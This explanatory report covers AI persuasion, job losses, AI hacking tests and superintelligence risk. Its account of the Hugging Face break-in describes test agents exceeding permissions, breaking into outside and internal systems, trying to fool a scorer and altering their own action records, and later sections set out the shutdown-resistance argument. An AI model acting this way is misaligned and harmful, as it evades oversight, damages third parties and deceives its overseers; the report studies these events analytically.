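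That explains what the researchers did wrong, but the harm from a lie also depends on how many people believe it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally dishonest campaigns each reach 100,000 people. The first convinces 3% of them, so it misleads 3,000 people. The second convinces 17% and misleads 17,000, which is more than five times the harm.

The reply is stronger for honest uses. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who found that conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. If the AI's claims are true and people know they are talking to an AI, it is hard to see whom this harms, and a more persuasive model would do more good. But their preprint also cites later work by Costello and others showing that language models can convince people to believe conspiracy theories. The outcome therefore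 depends on who uses the model and what the developer allows.

Requiring AI to identify itself would deal with the deception but might do little about the influence, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. A company that controls the most persuasive models could tilt public debates without lying, by deciding which positions the models will argue for, even if every customer had equal access. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with rich organisations. An AI system with aims of its own might use the same skill on the people assigned to oversee it, which is one possible route to loss of control.

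The safeguards on Reddit only partly worked. Alpert and Adams count 34 AI accounts. Reddit removed 21 of them, although the draft says members never said they suspected they were talking to AI. The ethics committee gave sensible advice, but the researchers were free to ignore it.

Outside experiments, a stronger limit on AI persuasion may be how little time people will give it. The AI achieved its results in conversations with paid participants that typically lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would give a political campaign that much time. But people return to the same chatbots repeatedly, and researchers have yet to test whether the effects of many conversations add up.

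## Jobs: harm that follows when software does the work well

Deceiving people is wrong no matter how well the software persuades them. Job losses are harder to classify, because people can lose their livelihoods to software that works correctly, at firms that deceive nobody.

### How automation changes the number of jobs

Software that takes over part of a job can replace the worker or help her do more in the same time. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites a large study of customer-support staff in which an AI assistant raised productivity, most of all among novices. An employer can respond by hiring fewer novices or by taking on more work with the same team. If the work becomes cheap enough, demand may grow so much that the employer needs extra staff.

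The result depends largely on the share of the work that software takes over and on how much demand grows. Suppose 100 people write reports, and software takes over 40% of the work on each report at almost no cost. If customers want as many reports as before, 60 people can write them all. If customers want twice as many, the firm needs 120. The rule is 100 × (1 − share automated) × (new demand ÷ old demand), which gives:

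| Share of the work automated | Demand unchanged | Demand up 50% | Demand doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 workers | 120 | 160 |
| 40% | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| 90% | 10 | 15 | 20 |

If software does 40% of the work, demand has to grow by two thirds to keep all 100 people employed. At 90%, it has to grow tenfold, and if software does the whole job, no increase in demand will keep them employed. Demand for some products also has little room to grow. For example, a household still files only one tax return a year if the price of preparing it halves.

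### Radiologists after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "People should stop training radiologists now". Inside Story quotes him as saying it was obvious that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

The ten years have passed, and radiologists are doing well. Nine years after the forecast, Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reported that the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had increased its radiology staff by 55%, to 400. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, and vacancy rates were the highest ever, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*,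 also reports that demand for radiologists is growing fast. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Workforce Census 2024* shows that Britain is short of radiologists too.

Works in Progress puts radiologists' average pay in the United States at $520,000 in 2025, 48% more than in 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez gives $571,000. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same period, so most of the 48% increase only kept up with inflation.

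Part of the explanation is that radiologists spend only 36% of their time reading images, according to Slashdot's summary of the Works in Progress article. Much of the rest goes to patients, teaching and administration. In the Swedish screening trial, AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. If AI cut the time spent on all image reading by the same share, radiologists would save about 16% of their time (44% of 36%), and a 19% rise in demand would use up that saving. According to the same summary, programs can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they move to a different hospital, and only 48% of radiologists use AI at all.

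Demand for scans has also grown. Issue Number One (2026) reports that older people have at least twice as many scans as the rest of the population, and that doctors order some scans because they fear being sued. The supply of radiologists has not kept up. RSNA's *As the Radiologist Shortage Continues, The Specialty Copes and Hopes for Change* attributes this to early retirements and too few federally funded training places.

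These causes make radiology weaker evidence for optimism than it appears. An early reply to Hinton, The Economist's *AI, radiology and the future of work*, argued that automation would make scans cheaper and so increase demand, much as the number of weavers rose when weaving became more automated. Demand did rise, but hospitals and radiologists attribute this to ageing patients and fear of lawsuits, which would have raised demand without AI. A shortage of trained people also raises pay whether or not the software is good.

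The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton made his statement in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was about skill at reading images, and it was partly right. According to Knowable Magazine, software now matches or exceeds radiologists at this, although the evidence from breast screening is more mixed. The advice to stop training radiologists also depended on image reading being nearly the whole job and on demand staying the same. Following it would have made today's shortage of radiologists much worse.

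Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists may still come true, only later than he expected. Hospitals keep people in charge partly because missing a disease can do so much harm. One commentator in Slashdot's *AI Led To an Increase In Radiologists* points out that driverless cars also seemed too risky to run without a driver before companies started doing it.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

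The outlook is worse for people starting out in office work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the same American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, using records from the payroll company ADP that covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, then compared workers of the same age across the groups.

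Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. The headline figure of 19% is the gap between these two sets of occupations, not the fall in the exposed set. If both had started with 100 young workers, the exposed set would now have 89 and the other 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110.

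Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of mass unemployment. Employment across all ages grew by about 4% in the most exposed group, compared with 6% in the whole sample. Firms are hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them more often than before.

The best evidence that AI is involved is that employment of young workers fell in occupations where AI mostly does the task for the user, but showed no such pattern where it mostly helps the user do it. This comparison relies on Anthropic's classification of requests to its Claude models. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the textbook knowledge that beginners bring, while experienced staff rely more on knowledge that nobody has written down.

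They present their results as descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. There are good reasons for this caution:

- The most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, so part of their later decline was a return to normal. But they were back to roughly their earlier position by November 2022, and have since dropped about 17 percentage points below it.
- Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves the difference between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 points to 9. Graduates may have had a hard time for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling. The comparison could also hide a real effect, since AI is good at exactly what colleges teach.
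- A national survey shows a much smaller difference for 2022 to 2024, about 2 points compared with 13 in the ADP sample, though the two agree closely on professional, information and financial services.

Iscenko and Millet (2026), responding to an earlier version of the study, called its conclusion that AI was the cause flawed. Interest rates are one alternative explanation, because they began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate hardly changed.

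### Remote work as a rival explanation

Remote work is a stronger alternative explanation. A beginner takes up her senior colleagues' time at first and becomes more useful as she learns. If everyone works from home, she is harder to supervise and probably learns more slowly, so a firm may prefer to hire someone with experience.

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones people can do from home. The rank correlation between AI exposure and suitability for remote work is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Researchers who measure only AI exposure can therefore mistake the effect of remote work for the effect of AI.

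Taken alone, much greater exposure to either AI or remote work predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When Lambert and Schindler analyzed both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often until they couldn't distinguish it from zero. The timing supports their finding, since junior hiring began to decline about six months before ChatGPT came out, according to the Harvard economist David Deming in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026). Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attribute 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame the Bots*.

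Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same kind of check on their payroll data and got a different result. Allowing for remote work reduced their 18-point difference only to 15. Among jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, young workers in exposed occupations also did worse. The two teams may disagree because Lambert and Schindler use online career profiles and define juniors mainly by position, whereas the payroll study goes by age.

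Remote work fits the start of the decline better than AI does, but AI better fits the evidence on tellers and receptionists. Both probably contribute, though nobody has yet established how much each does. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out strong effects of AI, and their data end in 2025. The relative size of the two effects matters for policy because, in their view, firms can learn to train beginners remotely, while a decline caused mainly by AI would need more drastic remedies.

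### Graduates in summer 2026

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks for an effect on the first graduating class likely to have entered workplaces where AI was widely used. It uses the government's monthly household survey to study 22- to 25-year-olds who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. Many new graduates enter the job market every summer, so it compares June to August 2026 with the same months in the previous four years.

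Unemployment among young graduates did not jump, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Fairlie and Wu then added graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking or had not yet started looking. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but the broader rate did not increase significantly in 2026 either. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that suit remote work.

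This null result is compatible with the gap in the payroll data. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's study and as one fewer young programmer in the payroll data. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, also found fewer young people in exposed occupations but no higher unemployment among them, and traced the decline to fewer people entering. So AI may be closing off some careers, but it has not yet left a noticeably larger share of graduates without work.

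### Ethical harm or the danger of being outperformed?

If AI explains even part of the gap, less able software would have harmed young workers less, because firms would have needed more of them. But a firm may also replace people with a program that does the job worse, because it costs far less. In that case, a better program would benefit customers but would not give the workers their jobs back.

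Loss of livelihood counts as an ethical harm in this report, even though it happens because the software does the work well. One view is that the same software can do very different amounts of harm, depending on how the gains are distributed and on government policy. If the report-writing firm pays each person $50,000 a year and no longer needs 40 of its 100 people, it saves $2 million a year in wages. It could spend that on retraining or shorter hours for everyone, or its owners could keep it. A government can tax the gain and support the people who lost their jobs.

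Public money for training could also prevent a shortage of experienced workers, which no firm has much reason to solve alone. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves money now and can hire experienced people from its competitors later. If every firm does this, few experienced people will be left to hire. Roughly the same thing would have happened in radiology if the field had followed Hinton's advice.

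The other view is that workers lose bargaining power as soon as software can do their jobs, whatever their employers intend. An employee can ask for a raise because the firm needs her. If a program can do her job for $10,000 a year, she is unlikely to be paid much more than that, and she is worse off even if she keeps her job. *Early U.S. Evidence of AI Impacts on Jobs in the College-Educated Workforce* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which productivity rises faster than wages and income shifts from workers to owners.

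The evidence on pay is mixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI. However, they could not see bonuses, and employers are slow to change salaries. Freelancers agree a new price for each job, so their pay can react faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%.

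For the workers affected so far, the first view seems closer to the truth, because most people still have work and a government could afford to help the rest. That view becomes less convincing as software takes over more kinds of work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the jobs and rising wages that followed earlier waves of technology to people's general abilities, which let them move to work the machines couldn't do. When The Economist reassured radiologists, it also assumed that AI would stay narrow for the foreseeable future. If general systems could do most of the other work too, taxes and benefits could still replace people's wages. But people would then depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the money. They would have no power to withhold their work, and could gradually lose influence as well as income.

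## Computer security: one skill that repairs systems and breaks into them

Large programs contain mistakes, and some of those mistakes let an outsider read files or run commands without permission. Defenders and attackers both have to find such a flaw and work out how dangerous it is. The defender then writes a correction, called a patch, while the attacker tries to use the flaw before everyone has installed the patch. Software that gets better at finding flaws therefore gets better at both repairing systems and breaking into them.

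Whether computer users end up safer depends largely on timing. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and defenders and attackers search it with equally good software. The defenders search first and issue patches for the flaws they find.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws attackers can use if the customer installs the patches | Flaws attackers can use if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 1 |
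| 50% | 2.5 | 5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 9 |

For the customer who installs patches, better software makes things worse and then better again, because very good software leaves attackers little to find. For the customer who doesn't, it only makes things worse. (The sums treat the two searches as independent. If both sides use the same model they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first.)

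### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well advanced models can attack computers. In its simpler tests, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

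A real attack takes many such steps in sequence, so AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

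Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts that May. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from three to six could be luck. The newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is stronger evidence of improvement.

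Both networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger protection and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models gained control of it without human help. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

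The five hours in that headline were the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. It also lists AISI's reservations:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work.
- Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to notice an attack and respond.
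- The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks, and one standard Windows protection was off.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports. But the NCSC considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. Real networks often have old equipment and forgotten accounts that Zero Energy lacked. AISI regards its results as a minimum measure of what the models can do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

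The pace of improvement has also surprised AISI. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the security tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a nearly sixfold increase per year. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a one-time jump. The December result makes that look less likely.

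### Speed, cost and scale

These tests don't show that the models are better hackers than the best people. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is AISI's estimate, not the result of a contest. A person who could finish the attack in that time would also be more reliable than a model that fails seven times in ten.

The models' clearest advantage is scale. An attacker can run many copies at once, and at $168 a run, $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success. The advantage shrinks if the first failure alerts a security team that blocks the rest, the kind of defence the simulated networks lacked.

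Criminals and hostile states already benefit from this skill. According to the NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient, and to let them work at larger scale. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though some of that increase may be because victims recognise the use of AI more often. One attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and Engadget reports that some of its online services were down for days. As with deceptive persuasion, a less capable model would have helped the people misusing it less.

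### Finding flaws in order to repair them

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview is exceptionally good at finding flaws that people had missed, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI also saw the model find and exploit flaws by itself. Anthropic called the model too powerful for general release and announced it alongside Project Glasswing, a security initiative. Restricting access makes sense if it gives defenders the head start assumed in the example of the ten flaws.

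But finding flaws protects nobody until someone repairs them. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch flaws within hours rather than days, and to take systems offline if they can't be patched or monitored. That is hard for a hospital whose scanner depends on an old computer. The NCSC admits that none of this advice is new, and the organisations that ignored it before AI gain least when defenders find more flaws.

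Safeguards can also hinder defenders. After the break-in of July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work. The company instead used an open model, which anyone can download and adapt, as its co-founder Thomas Wolf explained at a Helsinki conference covered by ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. A model can't easily distinguish a defender studying an attack from a criminal planning one, because both ask about the same methods.

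Open models remove that obstacle for both. Their developers are about four to six months behind the leading companies, so the NCSC expects open models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. Defenders with privileged access to the best models can therefore expect a lead of months, in which they need to make repairs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and data.

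The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a string of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

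OpenAI's account and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) give this sequence:

- *8 July.* An agent with an impossible task set up a message board, which OpenAI had not authorised. About 1,200 agents eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.
- *11 July.* The main attack on Hugging Face began. About 700 agents took part.
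- *12 and 13 July.* Activity fell sharply after many of the agents' runs ended. METR doesn't know why so many ended at the same time.
- *16 July.* Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in.
- *19 July.* A security alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents, which had by then also taken control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers.
- *20 and 21 July.* OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and made its role public.

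The attack had mostly ended a week before OpenAI learned of it. Willison (2026) adds in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already cancelled the stolen login details when OpenAI asked it to.

The agents did modest damage compared with the access they had gained. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. The agents also obtained login details for internal systems, and some copied private test data into a public dataset. But they had administrator-level control over several groups of Hugging Face's computers, and someone who wanted to destroy or steal customers' work could have done far more with it.

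### What the agents were after

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff to OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions, including the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked.

They found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents could produce correct flags without solving the tasks. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject flags obtained this way, so they looked for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the agents could have passed without the attack, using the flags they already had.

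Hugging Face's investigators had instead thought the agents were looking for the answers to the test. METR's explanation is probably better for most agents, because Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its computers but not the reasoning they had written. The two explanations also overlap. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, his summary of the same investigation, Greenblatt (2026) says that learning about the scorer was the most common reason for joining and that finding particular solutions was another.

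METR's evidence has limits. The records were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from the report, although METR says any important removals are noted in it. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate.

The records also show that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some wrote that it was unethical and left. One agent stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, then continued when another agent posted "GO". Others worked on altering the records of their own actions. Greenblatt says they seldom seemed motivated to deceive people and that all the false entries his team found were easy to notice.

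### Pauses in training

After the break-in, OpenAI paused the stage of training that rewards its newest models for succeeding at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

Despite the new precautions, there was another escape on 20 September, when an agent in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a wider pause covering training, testing and other tool use by its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

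In July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models broke into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company stopped external security tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explains in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

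### Was OpenAI careless?

Much of the evidence that OpenAI was careless comes from OpenAI itself. Its agents first left messages for one another in May, during training. In late May, an internal team noticed the messages and saw that agents were reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security staff who handled it did not realise that the agents had been communicating. They repaired the system, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

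OpenAI also had software that reads agents' reasoning and looks for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on the tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, since OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve the monitoring. Even so, there were tens of thousands of messages that an imperfect monitor could have caught.

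Training may also have made the problem worse. OpenAI found that agents in one training run cheated in increasingly elaborate ways, and that the training then reinforced the cheating.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*, his office argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to run models it knew were dangerous in a defective test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but had made only 27 cases public. The complaint doesn't claim that every loss of control was a successful attack. It also alleges that OpenAI detected the escape of 20 September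 within minutes but let the run continue for two more hours.

No court has tested these allegations. California wants an order forcing OpenAI to change its practices, which would probably matter more than the fines. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would pay $200,000, but the court could count violations differently.

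Other states are also pressing OpenAI for answers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office announced a coalition of 15 in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. METR's report can't settle whether OpenAI was careless, because METR's agreement with the company excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for outside researchers to investigate the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

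### Were the agents too capable?

The other reading starts from the fact that nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack. OpenAI says its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", and METR found nothing in their reasoning to suggest a person was behind it. The agents weren't after money or destruction either, and a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

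In the same careless conditions, a weaker model would have remained stuck on its impossible task. At both OpenAI and Hugging Face, these agents combined several flaws that the software's owners didn't know about. They also divided up the work and shared their discoveries, which let them do things that METR says none could have managed alone.

However, skill at hacking may not fully explain the difference. The model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for only about 5% of the activity. METR's report calls the main model "highly persistent", and OpenAI found that agents that did an especially large amount of reasoning were mostly responsible. Persistence is useful when a task is hard, but it is dangerous for an agent to keep trying for days when the task is impossible.

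Other abilities would have reduced the harm. An agent that was better at recognising an impossible task, or at checking who had the authority to say "GO", would have stopped. OpenAI now trains its models to do this. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT can cut a model's tendency to break into systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents across its models, and one agent was enough to start the message board.

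The break-in probably would not have happened without both the poor monitoring emphasized in one reading and the capable agents emphasized in the other. If its monitors had worked, OpenAI would have had a good chance of stopping the agents in time. Weaker agents would have done little that needed stopping, even with the same poor monitoring. The incident was therefore both an ethical failing and a danger that grew with the software's ability. It was not the permanent loss of control that Chan and colleagues fear, since OpenAI could stop the agents once it noticed them.

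Even careful organisations make mistakes, which makes carelessness alone a less reassuring explanation. OpenAI had reason to run the test with fewer safeguards, because testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. AISI did the same with Zero Energy. It also misconfigured its network, which gave the models more access than it had planned. But it ran the tests with the internet off, and its mistake affected only a fictional company.

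## A system better than people at most tasks

OpenAI could switch off the agents that had broken into Hugging Face once it noticed them. Many researchers are more afraid of a system that people could not switch off because it would be better than them at most tasks, including planning, persuading and finding flaws in computers. Nobody has built such a system, so the evidence consists of an argument about how it would behave, some measurements of today's less able systems, and whatever the earlier cases imply.

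### What general systems can do in late 2026

The best models already do very well at some kinds of work. They have taken over AISI's best-protected simulated network within hours, and Anthropic reports that its systems complete about a quarter of its research and development with only general direction. Much of this work involves code, where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt succeeded.

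Results are weaker in open-ended research. ASI-Bench tests models on 60 research projects from 11 sciences. According to the newsletter Turing Post, models attempted the projects with different amounts of help, from a full written procedure to only the goal and the data. Their scores dropped sharply without the procedure, and removing the remaining help made little further difference. The models seem much better at following a method than at choosing one. But the benchmark has only five or six projects per science on average, and people also do worse without instructions. A fair comparison with people would give scientists the same projects and the same help.

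In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) described his team's tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability here covers whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with small changes in its surroundings, can tell whether it succeeded, and fails in ways that people can repair.

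An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, which a company could safely give it. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, so someone would have to check everything it does. Narayanan found that both agents get the same score on the benchmarks his team examined.

Small gains in reliability can still have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a plan has 50 steps and a mistake in any of them ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the plan 36% of the time. Raising its per-step success rate to 99.5% raises its completion rate to 78%. The team's figures also stop in mid-2026, and AISI's December results show how quickly such figures can go out of date.

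In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson quoted the AI researcher François Chollet as saying that AI still "cannot operate without supervision" and can't do the whole of any job that existed in 2022. So today's models are general systems but are not better than people at most tasks.

### When such a system might arrive

In 2016 Oren Etzioni asked AI researchers when they expected superintelligence. About two thirds said in more than 25 years, and Etzioni concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the survey had not asked about threats. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. He and Dafoe pointed out that people take climate change seriously even though its worst effects are decades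 away.

Some people in the industry now expect important steps much sooner. Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that people might soon build a system able to develop its own successor. Chief scientists and co-founders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which Clark reprinted in his newsletter. It says that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" and warns that abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control the systems.

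Narayanan takes these companies seriously but thinks people confuse four different developments: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. In his view, none of them implies any of the others. A company could truthfully announce a self-improving system that only tries thousands of small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work. He expects that kind of progress in speed and efficiency, which a computer can measure, and much slower progress in creativity, which nobody knows how to test well. He thinks today's models are good enough to transform the economy but expects the change to take a couple of decades, because companies, laws and working habits change slowly.

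Forecasts that seem to conflict may therefore be about different things. Clark was writing about self-improvement, and Narayanan's couple of decades refers to the economy. Neither forecast gives a date for a system better than people at most tasks, and nobody has a method with a good record of predicting that date. Hinton expected software to overtake radiologists sooner than it did. Experts have also underestimated the pace of progress. Dafoe and Russell recall that on 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

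### The argument for danger

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the usual reasoning. In short, it runs as follows:

1. Developers build a system with broad abilities, including the ability to plan over long periods.
2. The system pursues a goal that differs from the one people intended.
3. It adopts sub-goals that help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on and keeping its resources and access.
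4. When people try to correct it or shut it down, it prevents them.
5. People can't undo the result.

A system's "goal" here is the outcome its actions tend to bring about. The system need not be conscious or hate anyone. Dafoe and Russell think the danger comes from using something more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, because its actions would be hard to predict and perhaps impossible to reverse.

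All five steps have to hold. To use invented numbers, if each step had a 50% chance of holding given that the earlier ones did, all five would have about a 3% chance of holding. At 80% each, the chance would be about 33%. Someone with moderate doubts about every step may therefore still have reason to worry, but showing that one step is nearly impossible would be enough to dismiss the conclusion.

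### Can anyone build it?

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) rejects the first step. He writes that nobody knows how to make superintelligent machines, or even whether they are possible, and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. The companies answer that their models will work out the rest by improving themselves. Newport calls this a story that futurists have told since the 1960s. He thinks the real danger is that companies chasing superintelligence become reckless, and he considers the Hugging Face break-in an example of this.

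A July 2026 essay in the online magazine *Persuasion* adds two objections. The first is that intelligence is a judgement, like beauty, so it makes little sense to say a machine has more of it than a person. The second is that self-improvement can't accelerate for ever, because nearly every real process eventually levels off.

Newport is right that nobody has shown how to build such a system. But an idea's age is weak evidence about whether it is true, and circumstances have changed since 1965, when I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion and no machine could do AI research. Swoboda and colleagues note that large models have gained abilities their developers did not predict. So superintelligence isn't necessarily far off just because nobody knows how to build it.

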